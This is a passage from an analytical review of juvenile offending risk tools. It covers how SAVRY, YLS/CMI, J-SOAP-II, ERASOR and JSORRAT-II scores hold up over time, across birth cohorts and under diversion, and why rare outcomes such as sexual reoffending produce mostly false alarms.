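Other research on short and long follow-ups is split. Viljoen and colleagues cite one study in which both tools still predicted reoffending over an average of ten years, but a ten-year total includes the early offences that are easiest to predict. The clearest evidence that scores lose accuracy quickly comes from a member of the Vancouver team. Gray (2021), in *Assessing Risk for Adverse Outcomes and Clinically Meaningful Change*, scored 87 adolescents in residential treatment for psychiatric and behavioral problems. The SAVRY and two similar tools generally predicted violence best within three months, and some scores then became much less accurate. But only 15 adolescents were still being observed after 180 days, and those at higher risk tended to stay longer. Gray also did all the scoring alone and could not avoid seeing the outcomes while reading the files. It is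 plausible that scores lose accuracy faster in a place designed to change people, but this study is too small to establish it.

The ranking held up in Vancouver, but the base rate fell. In the first three months, 23% of the young people had a new charge. In the second year 26% did, which is equivalent to about 7% every three months if the risk was spread evenly. A three-month forecast of 23%, made at the first assessment, would therefore have been more than three times too high by the second year, a calibration error that the AUC does not measure. Part of the fall may have come from probation orders ending, because young people could no longer be charged with breaching them. But the offending they reported in interviews also fell, by about 24% with each three-month step for violent offending and about 12% for all offending.

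### Whether a rising score is a warning

To test the dynamic change hypothesis, Viljoen and colleagues compared each teenager's score with that teenager's own average over the year and checked whether scores above that average were followed by a worse three months. This separates a teenager going through a bad spell from one who is always at high risk. New charges were too rare for the statistical model, so the researchers used the interviews instead.

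Changes in a teenager's score did not predict how many violent offences they reported. A teenager whose average SAVRY score was one point higher than another's reported about 14% more violent offences. But when a teenager scored one point above their own average, they reported about 2% fewer, with a margin of error from 6% fewer to 2% more. The study was small, but it was large enough to show that a one-point rise within a person is a weaker sign of violence than a one-point gap between people. The YLS/CMI showed the same pattern, and leaving out the items about the past did not change it for either tool.

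One explanation is that small changes in score are mostly noise. Viljoen and colleagues used the disagreement between pairs of raters to estimate that a score must move 7 points out of 48 on the SAVRY, or 9 out of 42 on the YLS/CMI, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. After a year, 22% of the young people had moved that far on the SAVRY (13% down and 9% up), and only 8% on the YLS/CMI. When a YLS/CMI score falls from 24 to 21, the label changes from "high" to "moderate", but a three-point fall is well within the error. Noise may not be the full explanation, however. If it were, average scores should have predicted offending less well for teenagers whose scores varied a lot, and the 2016 study found no sign of that.

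The tools may also miss real change. Raters judge most items over the past year, so an assessment after three months covers nine of the same twelve months. Scores on static items can only rise. Over the year, the average SAVRY total went from 25.1 to 24.3 and the average YLS/CMI total from 19.1 to 19.2, while the teenagers' chance of a new charge in any three months was falling toward about a third of its earlier level. The scores also changed no more than those on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which is supposed to measure lasting personality.

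The companion paper does contain some evidence that change matters. Among young people with the same first score, those whose YLS/CMI total fell further over the first three months were less likely to have a new official charge in the next six months, with a correlation of −0.26. The correlation for the SAVRY was −0.17. Once the first score is fixed, the size of the fall depends only on the second score, so these correlations mean that the second score added some information to the first.

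Viljoen and colleagues are cautious about this result because they ran many tests. After they corrected for this, only a worsening in the ratings for a teenager's friends still predicted a new charge. A reader who cares only about the two total scores could correct for just two tests, and the YLS/CMI result would survive that. Changes in the total scores did not predict violent charges on either tool, but only 15 young people had a violent charge in those six months.

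Another possibility is that ordinary probation changes teenagers too little for any tool to detect. The amount of treatment the Vancouver participants received had no clear relation to changes in their scores. An earlier study, *Changes in J-SOAP-II and SAVRY Scores* (Viljoen, Gray and colleagues, 2017), found far more change among 163 boys in a Nebraska residential program for adolescents who had committed sexual offences. It scored them at admission and at discharge, just over a year later on average. Their average total on the SAVRY's dynamic risk items fell from 17.7 to 12.6 out of 28. For 31% of the boys the fall was too large to put down to rater error, and no boy's total rose by that much.

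The boys who improved most were as likely as the others to reoffend at one year, at two years, and over the full follow-up, which averaged eight years. The discharge scores predicted reoffending no better than the admission scores. For any new arrest, the AUC of the SAVRY's dynamic items was 0.61 at admission and 0.57 at discharge, a difference well within the margin of error.

There were two exceptions, which contradict each other. Clear improvement on one scale of the J-SOAP-II, a tool for adolescents who have sexually offended, went with fewer new arrests for sexual offences, while clear improvement on another went with more. Only 12 boys had such an arrest, so neither finding is reliable. Viljoen and colleagues suggest that some boys did well under the program's structure and lost their gains when they went home. The ratings are also open to doubt because the raters worked from the program's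 own notes and may have expected to see progress. The admission scores predicted poorly here too, so changes in them were unlikely to predict well.

Studies of adults more often find that people whose scores fall reoffend less. Many of these studies followed patients in psychiatric hospitals or people in specialized treatment, so the results may not carry over to teenagers on probation. The effects are also small. In a 2007 study of adult sex offenders by Olver, Wong and others, the correlation between improvement and reoffending was −0.09 overall and −0.15 among high-risk offenders. A study of 156 people would fail to detect a correlation of −0.15 about half the time. The Vancouver result therefore does not rule out an effect of the size found in adults. But an effect that small would rarely justify a different decision about one person.

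Some studies of young people have also found a link between changes in risk and reoffending. *The Relationship Between Changes in Dynamic Risk Factors and the Predictive Validity* (Clarke, Peterson-Badali and Skilling, 2017) examined YLS/CMI scores among young people on probation. The average score fell over time, and young people whose total scores fell were less likely to reoffend. *An examination of change in dynamic risk of offending over time* (2016), a study of serious juvenile offenders, found that more recent risk indicators predicted rearrest better.

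Age may explain some of the disagreement. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Factors for First Time Juvenile Offenders* (Truijens, Tram and Caceres-Licos, 2021) cites Dutch research that found static factors became more important from about age 15. The Vancouver participants were mostly older than that, and a change in a 13-year-old's score might be more informative.

### What an assessor learns by coming back

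There is some evidence that assessors learn more about a teenager on a second visit. Viljoen and colleagues cite work by Hilterman and others in Catalonia, where assessors using the SAVRY gave higher ratings on historical items such as maltreatment the second time. A teenager's distant past does not change between interviews, so the first assessment had probably missed part of it. Hilterman also found that some young people's scores rose over time while others' fell, which a group average can hide.

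In Vancouver, knowing a teenager from earlier assessments did not improve the predictions. A different assistant carried out about a quarter of the reassessments, so Viljoen and colleagues tested both whether the assistant had assessed the teenager before and how many earlier assessments anyone had done. Neither made the scores better at predicting self-reported offending over the next three months. The assistants may have learned most of what they needed at the start, from the justice file and a full interview. A probation officer with less time might gain more from a second meeting.

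Viljoen and colleagues also compared the first score with the average of all the scores from the year.

| Tool and outcome | AUC of first score | AUC of average score |
|---|---|---|
| SAVRY, any charge | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SAVRY, violent charge | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| YLS/CMI, any charge | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| YLS/CMI, violent charge | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The margins of error overlapped, so the researchers concluded that the first score and the average did not differ. The difference could still be real, especially since both scores describe the same people, and the average did better in all four comparisons. However, the first score was used to predict months 6 to 18 and the average months 12 to 24. If the gain is real, it probably comes from averaging out rater error, just as the average of several blood pressure readings is more reliable than a single reading. In that case, an agency that has assessed a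 teenager several times within a year would predict better from the average score than from the latest one.

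## A Chicago model applied to children born a few years later

In Vancouver, risk scores ranked the same teenagers about equally well for two years. But agencies usually score people born years after those in the developers' data. If offending or arrests fall between generations, the scores will be too high. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) measured this error in Chicago in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*.

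### Two generations from one city

The data come from the Project on Human Development in Chicago Neighborhoods, which began in the mid-1990s with children from newborns to 18-year-olds in a representative sample of the city's neighborhoods. Researchers interviewed the families three times, about two and a half years apart. Between 2011 and 2013 they went back to a random sample from four of the age groups, and they later added Illinois arrest records up to 2020. The resulting sample has 1,057 people, divided into an older cohort born between 1979 and 1988, who were 9, 12 or 15 at the start, and a younger cohort born in the mid-1990s, who were newborns.

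Many long-running studies of crime follow a single birth cohort, so they can't show whether the next cohort will turn out the same way. The Chicago project could, partly by luck. Robert Sampson, a Harvard sociologist and co-author of the cohort bias paper, says in the Harvard Gazette's *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026) that the researchers had no idea violence would plummet just as their youngest participants were born.

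Montana and colleagues trained models on the older cohort to predict whether a person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. One model used six classic risk factors: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty (whether the family received welfare), the caregiver's marital status and the caregiver's immigrant generation. Another used 35 factors, including aggression, household income and the neighborhood's rate of violent crime. The researchers fitted each model with four methods, from ordinary logistic regression to random forests, which combine many decision trees. All four gave similar results, so a more complex algorithm would not have solved the problem. The main results come from a logistic regression on the six factors and a lasso on all 35. A lasso is a regression that shrinks its weights to avoid fitting noise.

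| Model | AUC, older cohort | AUC, younger cohort | Calibration slope, older | Calibration slope, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six factors | 0.726 | 0.669 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 35 factors | 0.730 | 0.712 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The researchers calculated the calibration slope by plotting whether each person had an arrest against the predicted probability and fitting a straight line through zero. A slope of 1 means that predictions match reality on average. The six-factor model's slope of 0.53 means that the actual arrest rate was about 53% of the predicted rate, so the model overpredicted arrests by 89% (1/0.53 = 1.89). Among people in the younger cohort to whom it gave a 40% chance of arrest, roughly 21% would have had one. The larger model overpredicted by 56%.

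The AUC barely reflects this problem. Any model does slightly better on the people it was built on, so the drop from 0.730 to 0.712 might not be due to a difference between generations. An agency that checked only the larger model's AUC would have concluded that the model still worked, even though it was overstating the risk by more than half.

The harm this does depends on how the scores are used. If a city offers 50 places in a mentoring program to the 50 teenagers with the highest scores, only the order matters. But a court that detains everyone with a predicted risk above 40% would detain people whose real risk is about half what the model predicts. The error also affects estimates of what prevention is worth. Montana and colleagues point to the Perry Preschool program, whose participants were born around 1960, just as a long rise in crime was beginning. Evaluators put its benefits, including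 less crime, at more than seven times its cost. If a program prevents the same share of arrests in a generation with half as many, it will prevent half as many arrests, so the old ratio may not hold.

Overprediction appeared in every racial group. For the six-factor model, the slope in the younger cohort was 0.45 for white people and others (mostly Asian), 0.49 for Latinos and 0.60 for Black people. In the older cohort, the slopes were all close to 1. The groups are small (the white and other group has 242 people across both cohorts), so the differences between groups may be due to chance. Sampson writes in Vital City, an online magazine about urban policy, that arrest rates fell most among the most disadvantaged, particularly poor Black youth. The smaller proportional error for Black people is consistent with this, because a modest proportional fall from a high rate can still be the largest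 in percentage points.

Adding arrest history to the models reduced the overprediction but did not eliminate it. Montana and colleagues tested this because real tools rely heavily on criminal records, which might correct the problem by giving fewer points to a generation with fewer arrests. They added whether a person was arrested at 17 or 18 and predicted arrests from 19 to 24. The slopes rose only to 0.60 and 0.74, still an overprediction of about 67% and 35%. Using arrests from ages 10 to 16, or from 17 to 21 with a shorter prediction period, gave similar results. The models also overpredicted for people with very low self-control and for the quarter of the sample with the highest predicted risk.

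The sample came from the general population, though, while the juvenile tools used by courts score young people who are already in trouble. Montana and colleagues expect to find cohort bias in those tools too, but they leave that to future work.

### Correcting for a new base rate

The simplest cause of such an error is base-rate shift, meaning the predicted behavior is more or less common in the group an agency scores than in the developers' data. If nothing else has changed, a short calculation corrects the scores.

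The calculation uses odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 50% is odds of 1 and 20% is odds of 0.25. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a particular person reoffends are the odds for the whole group multiplied by a factor for what the tool knows about that person. The factor compares how common the person's characteristics are among reoffenders with how common they are among everyone else. If reoffending becomes rarer but reoffenders still look the same, only the group odds change, and the new odds for each person are

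new odds = old odds × [*b*₂/(1 − *b*₂)] / [*b*₁/(1 − *b*₁)]

where *b*₁ is the old base rate and *b*₂ the new one.

Suppose the base rate falls from 40% to 20%. The group odds fall from 0.667 to 0.25, so everyone's odds are multiplied by 0.375. A teenager whom the old tool correctly put at 50% had odds of 1, and now has odds of 0.375, or a 27% chance. A risk of 80% becomes 60%, and one of 20% becomes 9%. Halving every score would be wrong because high risks fall by a smaller proportion than low ones.

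In a logistic regression, this correction changes only the intercept, the constant that the model adds to the weights for a person's characteristics to get the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying everyone's odds by 0.375 is the same as lowering the intercept by 0.98, and it keeps the scores in the same order.

### Why a new intercept was not enough

To test whether this would have repaired the Chicago model, Montana and colleagues refitted the six-factor regression to the younger cohort and compared the two sets of weights. A positive weight raises the predicted risk of arrest and a negative one lowers it. The last column gives the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the true weights were equal.

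| Item | Weight, older cohort | Weight, younger cohort | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.77 | −1.70 | under 0.1% |
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 | 84% |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 | 88% |
| Family poverty | 0.21 | −0.11 | 7% |
| Single caregiver | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Divorced, separated or widowed caregiver | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.2% |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.50 | 0.45 | 0.1% |

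The intercept fell by 0.93, which alone cuts the odds of arrest by about 60% for people with the same characteristics. Several weights changed too. Having an immigrant caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older cohort but a higher risk in the younger one. The weight on family poverty disappeared, although that change could be chance, and the weight on having a single caregiver grew. A developer who adjusted only the intercept would have corrected the average prediction but still overstated the risk for some kinds of family and understated it for others.

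These particular changes are not a reliable guide to what happened to immigrant or single-parent families in Chicago because, according to Montana and colleagues, which weights change depends on which other factors are in the model. They claim that the weights as a set are unstable, and the evidence for that is reasonably good.

Unstable weights also change who ranks as highest-risk. The researchers scored the younger cohort with two models, one trained on the older cohort and one trained on the younger cohort itself, and compared the people each placed in the highest-risk quarter. Across eight versions, the overlap averaged 53% and ranged from 44% to 64%, compared with 25% expected by chance. If the model trained on the younger cohort is more accurate, nearly half the people the outdated model placed in the highest-risk quarter did not belong there.

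The 53% probably exaggerates the effect of generation. The younger cohort is only about a third of the sample, so a model trained on it will be quite noisy. As a check, the researchers compared different methods within the older cohort and found overlaps of 65% to 98%. But those models were all trained on the same people, and two models trained on different people will disagree more even if those people all belong to one generation. Splitting the older cohort in half and training a model on each half would have been a fairer comparison.

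The weight on self-control was almost the same in both generations. *Marked by Time*, Sampson's 2026 book about the Chicago cohorts, reports that people born in the 1980s with high self-control had the same arrest rate at age 20 as people born in the 1990s with low self-control. Sampson concludes that the meaning of self-control, in terms of outcomes such as arrest, had changed. The 2023 weights suggest a narrower conclusion, that low self-control raised the odds of arrest by about as much in both generations but everyone in the younger generation started from lower odds. If so, changing the model's intercept would have been enough to correct for the difference on that item.

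### Whether behavior or policing changed

Fewer arrests do not necessarily mean fewer crimes. Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, makes this point in *Crime and the Criminologists*, his review of Sampson's book in the Washington Free Beacon. He argues that if arrest rates fall across society, each person's risk of arrest falls automatically, whether or not anyone offends less. He therefore considers the fall in individual risk a tautology that does not undermine the view that character drives crime.

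This argument has some force as a point about character, and the steady weight for self-control supports it. But it doesn't justify relying on the tools, because they usually predict an arrest or some other official record, and a judge who reads an incorrect "60%" will act on it regardless of why it is wrong. Lehman accepts this, and counts the warning about outdated risk tools among the book's best conclusions.

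Sampson attributes about half of the gap between the cohorts to law enforcement and half to behavior. In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) sort the same 1,057 people into three groups by their arrests at each age. About 79% had almost none, 17% had a moderate number that peaked around age 19, and 4.5% averaged more than one a year at the peak. The middle group made up 21% of the older cohort but only 8.6% of the younger one. The high-rate group fell from 4.9% to 3.7%, a difference that could be chance. So the share of teenagers who go through a spell of arrests and then stop seems to depend heavily on when they were born, and the share of persistent offenders much less.

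Between the ages of 17 and 24, people in the older cohort averaged 1.16 arrests and those in the younger cohort 0.61. When Neil's figures for each group are weighted by the group's size, drug arrests fell by nearly 70% and arrests for violence by about 30%. Police have far more choice about whether to make drug arrests than arrests for violence, and Sampson told the Harvard Gazette that drug arrests fell by 70% in Chicago between 1995 and 2021 while drug use stayed flat. Yet when Montana and colleagues excluded drug arrests, the overprediction was nearly the same. Drug policing mostly changed how often the most-arrested people were arrested again, while the models predicted only whether a person had any arrest.

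The California data are a cleaner measure of behavior, because the analysis counts only violent felonies, for which police have less discretion. In a report for the research institute PPIC, Lofstrom and colleagues found a 20 to 25% drop between generations, close to the rough Chicago figure for violence. The violent felony arrest rate for 18-year-olds fell from 1,299 per 100,000 in 2010 to 689 in 2019, while the overall rate for adults up to 52 rose slightly. By 2018, 18-year-olds were less likely than the average adult in that age range to be arrested for a violent felony, for the first time in decades of data.

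A person's birth year is the calendar year minus their age, so an analyst who has fully adjusted for age and calendar year can't also measure the effect of birth year without a further assumption. Lofstrom and colleagues got around this by adjusting for five-year blocks of time instead of single years. The result depends partly on that choice, but the drop also appears when they adjust for age alone.

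In their analysis, the adjusted rate of violent offending stayed roughly flat for people born from 1960 until the early 1990s, and then fell. A developer who had tested a tool on successive generations until about 2008 would have found that birth year made little difference to violent offending, but this would not have held for the next group of teenagers.

### When a system sends minor cases elsewhere

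A tool's base rate can also change when officials change which young people reach the stage where it is used. In England and Wales, youth justice services now deal with many children through diversion, meaning support or other measures without a caution or a court sentence. About 13,500 outcomes involving these services in 2025 were diversions, 43% of the total, according to Solicitor News' *Youth Justice Board highlights scale of diversion across England and Wales* (2026). The Youth Justice Board, the public body that oversees the system, announced in *Record lows in Youth Justice Annual Statistics 2024-25* (2026) that fewer children than ever were entering the system for the first time, and credited prevention, diversion and community-based responses.

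The children who remain in the system differ from those it used to handle. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *Youth Justice Board annual statistics 2024-2025* reports that the offences of children who reach custody are becoming more serious, and that children who reoffend do so more often. For the previous year, the centre's *Youth Justice Board annual statistics 2023-2024* (2025) reports that the reoffending rate rose for the first time in ten years, while fewer children came into contact with the system. Removing the easier cases would produce this pattern, but so could a real change in behavior.

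Suppose police refer 1,000 children a year. Of these, 600 have committed minor offenses and 20% of them will reoffend, while 400 have committed serious offenses and 50% of them will reoffend. The overall rate is 32%. Police then start diverting 500 of the minor cases, chosen at random. Of the 500 children still referred, 44% will reoffend, although no child's behavior has changed.

A tool that takes account of the offence would still be right, since it gives 20% to minor cases and 50% to serious ones. A developer who saw the base rate rise from 32% to 44% and applied the odds formula would raise those predictions to 29% and 63%, making both wrong. The formula works when the outcome becomes more or less common but the people who have it have the same characteristics as before. Here the mix of people has changed, and the tool's predictions already account for that. Its AUC would still fall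 from 0.67 to 0.60, because there are fewer low-risk children to rank below the others. An agency might conclude that the tool was failing when its probabilities were as accurate as before.

Diversion does make the probabilities wrong if police decide whom to divert using a factor the tool leaves out. Suppose 450 of the 600 minor offenders come from settled homes and reoffend at a rate of 10%, while the other 150 reoffend at 50%. The average is 20%, which is what the tool predicts. If police divert the 450, the tool will still give 20% to the remaining minor offenders, although half of them will reoffend. The odds formula would raise their prediction only to 35%, and would raise the prediction for serious offenders from 50%, which was correct, to 68%.

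A national reoffending rate can't show which of these has happened. An agency would have to compare predicted and actual rates for each kind of case, using children who went through the system after diversion expanded. It would also need to follow the diverted children. Otherwise its next tool would be built without data on the children the agency should be most willing to leave alone.

### Updating a tool and what limits it

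The simplest remedy Montana and colleagues propose is to update tools often, which agencies seldom do. Gaps of ten or even more than 15 years are common. New York City introduced a tool in 2003 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, and used it unchanged until 2020. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's New York branch co-wrote the report on updating it. Jens Ludwig, who directs the Crime Lab, published a comment on the cohort bias paper with Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan in the same journal in 2023 (Ludwig, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2025).

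The quickest way to update a model is recalibration. A developer keeps the model's weights and adjusts the intercept, or rescales all the scores, until predictions match recent outcomes. This needs little data, since about 320 recent cases are enough to estimate a base rate of 30% to within five percentage points. In Chicago, recalibration would have removed most of the average overprediction, which was the larger error, without changing how the model ranked children by risk.

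Fitting new weights could also improve the ranking, but it takes many more cases, and recent cases are always scarce. Montana and colleagues suggest fitting the new model to every record but counting older ones for less. If a record loses half its weight every three years, 20 years of data carry about as much information as eight and a half years of equally weighted data. If it loses half its weight every year, they carry about as much as three. For a county that sees 200 young people a year, that is equivalent to about 600 cases, which is few for a model with 35 weights. Discounting old records faster makes a model more current but its weights less precise, and nobody has yet tested what rate suits juvenile justice.

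A developer updating the model must wait until people turn 25 to learn who was arrested between 17 and 24. In 2026, the developer would have to use data on people born in 2001 or earlier to score 17-year-olds born in 2009, a gap of at least eight years. The gap between the Chicago cohorts was 6 to 17 years. A tool that predicts only two years ahead can use much more recent data, which is a good reason to prefer short-term predictions even when a court would like a long-term one.

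Developers could try to account for the change by adding data on current conditions to the model, such as local crime rates or the amount of unstructured time teenagers spend together. Montana and colleagues added neighborhood poverty, ethnic makeup and housing figures from when participants were 9, 13 and 17, but the overprediction did not shrink. Citywide or national conditions are even harder to use because everyone born in the same year in the same city shares them. A study of two cohorts therefore provides close to two data points on the effects of those conditions, however many people it follows.

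A developer also cannot assume that the trend will continue downward. The younger Chicago cohort grew up with less violence than the older one, but its members were in their late teens and twenties during the gun homicide spikes of 2016 and 2021. Sampson says that by their mid-twenties they had been victims of gun violence at rates similar to those of people born in the 1980s. A tool adjusted for a safer generation could then have underestimated the risk.

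Sampson argues in Vital City that updating the tools is necessary but not enough, and that governments should put less effort into predicting who will offend and more into the conditions that prevent crime. Neither Sampson nor Montana and colleagues propose abandoning the tools. Montana and colleagues point out that judges may also suffer from cohort bias. A judge may still be using an idea of a dangerous 17-year-old formed in 1995, with no calibration slope to show how outdated it is.

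## Predicting rare sexual reoffending by adolescents

The Chicago models overestimated the risk of arrest in early adulthood, which is a fairly common outcome. Courts also want predictions of rare outcomes, such as sexual reoffending by adolescents, and for these even a fairly accurate tool gives mostly false alarms. Most young people who have committed a sexual offence have no second one on record, although many go on to commit other kinds of crime. Yet in the United States, a young person whom the law classes as sexually dangerous may have to join a sex offender register, sometimes for life.

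### Four tools and how developers built them

Clinicians mostly use three tools designed for adolescents. The J-SOAP-II (Juvenile Sex Offender Assessment Protocol-II) has 28 items drawn from a review of earlier research. Two of its scales cover sexual preoccupation and impulsive or antisocial behavior, mainly in the past. The other two cover response to treatment and stability in the community, which can change. The ERASOR (Estimate of Risk of Adolescent Sexual Offense Recidivism) also draws on a research review, but the assessor makes the final judgment, as with the SAVRY.

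*Development and Validation of the Juvenile Sexual Offense Recidivism Risk Assessment Tool-II* describes how Epperson and Ralston built the tool, known as the JSORRAT-II, from the case files of all 636 juveniles in Utah who had sexually offended between 1990 and 1992. They used regression to select the facts that best predicted another sexual offence before age 18. The resulting 12 items are all static, such as the number of earlier court findings and a history of special education.

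Some assessors have also used the Static-99, an actuarial tool for adult men, on teenagers. It gives points for being young and for being unmarried, so nearly every teenager starts with a raised score.

Viljoen, Mordell and Beneteau (2012), in *Prediction of Adolescent Sexual Reoffending*, pooled 33 studies of these tools, covering 6,196 male adolescents with an average age of about 16. The typical follow-up was six years. On average, 10.9% reoffended sexually and 49.4% committed a new offence of any kind.

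| Tool | Items | How the assessor reaches a result | AUC, sexual reoffending | AUC, general reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-SOAP-II | 28, static and dynamic | adds up points | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ERASOR | 25, mostly dynamic | judges the risk low, moderate or high | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| JSORRAT-II | 12, all static | adds up points | 0.64 | too few studies |
| Static-99 | 10, all static | adds up points | 0.67 | too few studies |

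The differences between the tools could all be due to chance. The researchers had expected the adolescent tools to predict reoffending better than the Static-99, but they did not, perhaps because some of the same facts predict it in both adolescents and adults. The Static-99 is still a poor choice for teenagers because it adds points for being young, which probably overstates their risk.

Individual studies disagree widely. *Assessment of Risk for Sexual Reoffense in Juveniles Who Commit Sexual Offenses*, Rich's review for the US Department of Justice, lists AUCs from 0.51 to 0.83 for the J-SOAP-II total score. Two of the tool's developers worked on the study with the highest AUC. The lowest came from a study in Singapore, where only about eight of 104 boys reoffended sexually, so one or two boys could have changed the result substantially. Viljoen and colleagues tested nine possible explanations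 for the disagreement, including developer involvement and length of follow-up, and found support for none of them.

### What happened to the JSORRAT-II's accuracy

The JSORRAT-II started with an AUC that no later study came close to.

| Young people scored | New sexual offence counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 636 in Utah, whose files the developers used to build the tool | before 18 | 0.89 |
| The same 636 | at any age | 0.79 |
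| The same 636 | after 18 only | 0.64 |
| 566 in Utah, from 1996–97 | before 18 | 0.65 |
| 529 in Iowa, from 2000–06 | before 18 | 0.70 |
| 169 in a residential program | at any age | 0.53 |

The tool's accuracy fell from 0.89 for offences before 18 to 0.64 for offences in adulthood. The developers suggested that different risk factors may matter after 18, but most of this fall may be the ordinary loss of accuracy when a tool is tested on data it was not fitted to. The developers had fitted the items to offences before 18 in the same 636 cases, so the 0.89 is not a fair baseline. They had not fitted them to adult offences, so the 0.64 is a fairer figure. It is almost the same as the 0.65 for offences before 18 in the next Utah group.

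*Cross-Validation of the JSORRAT-II in Iowa* found that the tool's accuracy depended on the young person's age and how long they had spent outside secure facilities. Rich reports AUCs of 0.73 to 0.74 for those aged 11 to 15 and 0.56 for those aged 16 and 17. A 17-year-old has less than a year in which a new offence can count as juvenile, so there is little to predict.

The ERASOR may lose accuracy quickly. Its lead developer, Worling, and two colleagues found that assessors' ratings had an AUC of 0.82 over an average of 1.4 years and 0.61 over 3.7 years, and suggested that the adolescents had changed. Only about 18 of the 191 young people reoffended sexually even in the longer period, so both figures are rough. By contrast, *Long-Term Predictive Validity of the Juvenile Sex Offender Assessment Protocol–II* followed 166 young people for an average of 10.75 years and found that the J-SOAP-II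 total still predicted sexual reoffending in adulthood.

The tools' developers limit how long an assessment remains valid. The J-SOAP-II requires a new assessment every six months. *Scoring Guidelines for the Juvenile Sexual Offense Recidivism Risk Assessment Tool-II* (Epperson, Ralston and colleagues, 2009) states that every assessment expires when the adolescent turns 18.

### How rare sexual reoffending is

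Caldwell (2016), in *Quantifying the Decline in Juvenile Sexual Recidivism Rates*, found that the average rate of sexual reoffending was 10.30% in studies from 1980 to 1995 and 2.75% in studies from 2000 to 2015, a drop of 73%. Shorter follow-ups do not explain the drop, because the year of a study still predicted its rate after Caldwell controlled for follow-up time.

Later work makes the fall in sexual reoffending look less certain. Lussier, McCuish and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analysis of trends in general, sexual, and violent recidivism among youth*, put the rate at 8% over about five years. It was 8 to 9% in samples from before 2000 and 5% in those from 2000 to 2009, a difference that could be due to chance. Carpentier, Jouvet and colleagues (2026), in *From Adolescence to Adulthood*, think it probably reflects differences in method.

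The rate also depends on how long researchers follow the group. Carpentier and colleagues followed 351 boys whom a Canadian forensic clinic had assessed between 1992 and 2002, until they were 37 on average. By then 13.4% had a new sexual charge, mostly from the early years of follow-up, and 62.4% had a new charge of any kind. Hargreaves and Francis (2014), in *The long term recidivism risk of young sexual offenders*, found a rate of 7% after five years and 13% after 35 among 920 young people in England and Wales. So 3% is a reasonable figure for a recent group over a few years, but it is at the low end and is not a lifetime risk.

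These are all rates of detected reoffending. Many victims never go to the police, and the police do not solve every case they hear about. Researchers found that prosecutions of boys for sexual offences fell and plea bargains rose after states began notifying the public about registered offenders. A boy who pleads guilty to ordinary assault instead of a sexual offence does not appear in the statistics as a sexual reoffender, so part of the fall in reoffending rates since the 1990s could be due to a change in charging. Half of the JSORRAT-II's items count only charged offences, so the same change would lower scores too. But supervision can raise detection, because officers are more likely to catch someone they are watching.

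### The arithmetic of a rare outcome

If 3% of a group of 1,000 young people will reoffend sexually, a tool with sensitivity and specificity of 0.7 will flag 21 of the 30 who reoffend and 291 of the 970 who do not. Only 21 of the 312 flags are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 7%. Nine of the 688 young people who are not flagged will reoffend, so predicting that an unflagged person will not reoffend is right almost 99% of the time. This is only slightly better than predicting that none of the 1,000 will reoffend, which is right 97% of the time.

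A tool of the same accuracy would do far better at predicting offending of any kind. At the 49% base rate that Viljoen and colleagues found, 69% of the adolescents it flagged would offend.

The example also overstates the accuracy of the real tools. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, as in the model of the Vancouver results, a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7 correspond to an AUC of 0.77. An AUC of 0.67 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.62. The table shows how the result changes with the base rate and accuracy.

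| Sensitivity | Specificity | Base rate | Correct flags per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 3% | 19 | 369 | 5% |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 3% | 21 | 291 | 7% |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 8% | 56 | 276 | 17% |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 13% | 91 | 261 | 26% |
| 0.70 | 0.978 | 3% | 21 | 21 | 50% |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 3% | 29 | 29 | 50% |

For half the flags to be correct at a 3% base rate, the tool must flag reoffenders at about 32 times the rate it flags the others, who outnumber them 32 to 1. If it still catches 70% of reoffenders, it can wrongly flag only about 2% of the others. Doing both requires an AUC of about 0.96, far above anything in this field. Machine learning might improve on the present tools, and *Development and Validation of an Actuarial Risk Assessment Tool for Juveniles* describes a federally funded prototype that applies machine learning to administrative records.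 But it would have to raise the AUC most of the way from 0.67 to 0.96.

Raising the cut-off on an existing tool does not solve the problem. Under the same bell-curve model, a tool with an AUC of 0.77 reaches a PPV of 50% only when the cut-off is so high that the tool flags about one young person in 2,700 and misses more than 99% of those who reoffend. With an ordinary cut-off and a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7, half of those flagged would reoffend only in a group where 30% reoffend overall.

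Most flags would still be wrong if undetected offences were counted. If the true reoffending rate were three times the recorded 3%, and the tool identified undetected reoffenders as well as recorded ones, about 19% of flags would be right.

Viljoen and colleagues concluded that the tools are useful for assessing risk but may be too imprecise for decisions such as preventive detention or lifetime registration. Professional judgment may not correct the tools' false alarms. Carpentier and colleagues cite research in which professionals often overrode these young people's scores, usually to raise the risk level, in some cases from low to moderate or high.

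### Registration as a response to risk

In 2006 the US Congress passed the Adam Walsh Act, whose national standards require young people aged 14 and over to register as sex offenders if a court has found them responsible for certain violent sexual offences. According to the R Street Institute's *The costs and benefits of subjecting juveniles to sex-offender registration and notification*, a registered person must appear in person to give identifying information, such as fingerprints or DNA samples, supply a new photograph at least once a year and report changes in circumstances.

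The federal rule is based on the offence, not a risk score. It effectively flags everyone in a category, so its PPV is that category's base rate of sexual reoffending. Some states have instead built risk tools to meet their registration requirements. New Jersey's developers followed 231 boys for an average of 8.5 years, and 25% of those rated high risk and 19% of those rated moderate risk reoffended sexually. Rich also cites an independent study in which the New Jersey tool and similar ones from Texas and Wisconsin did not predict sexual reoffending.

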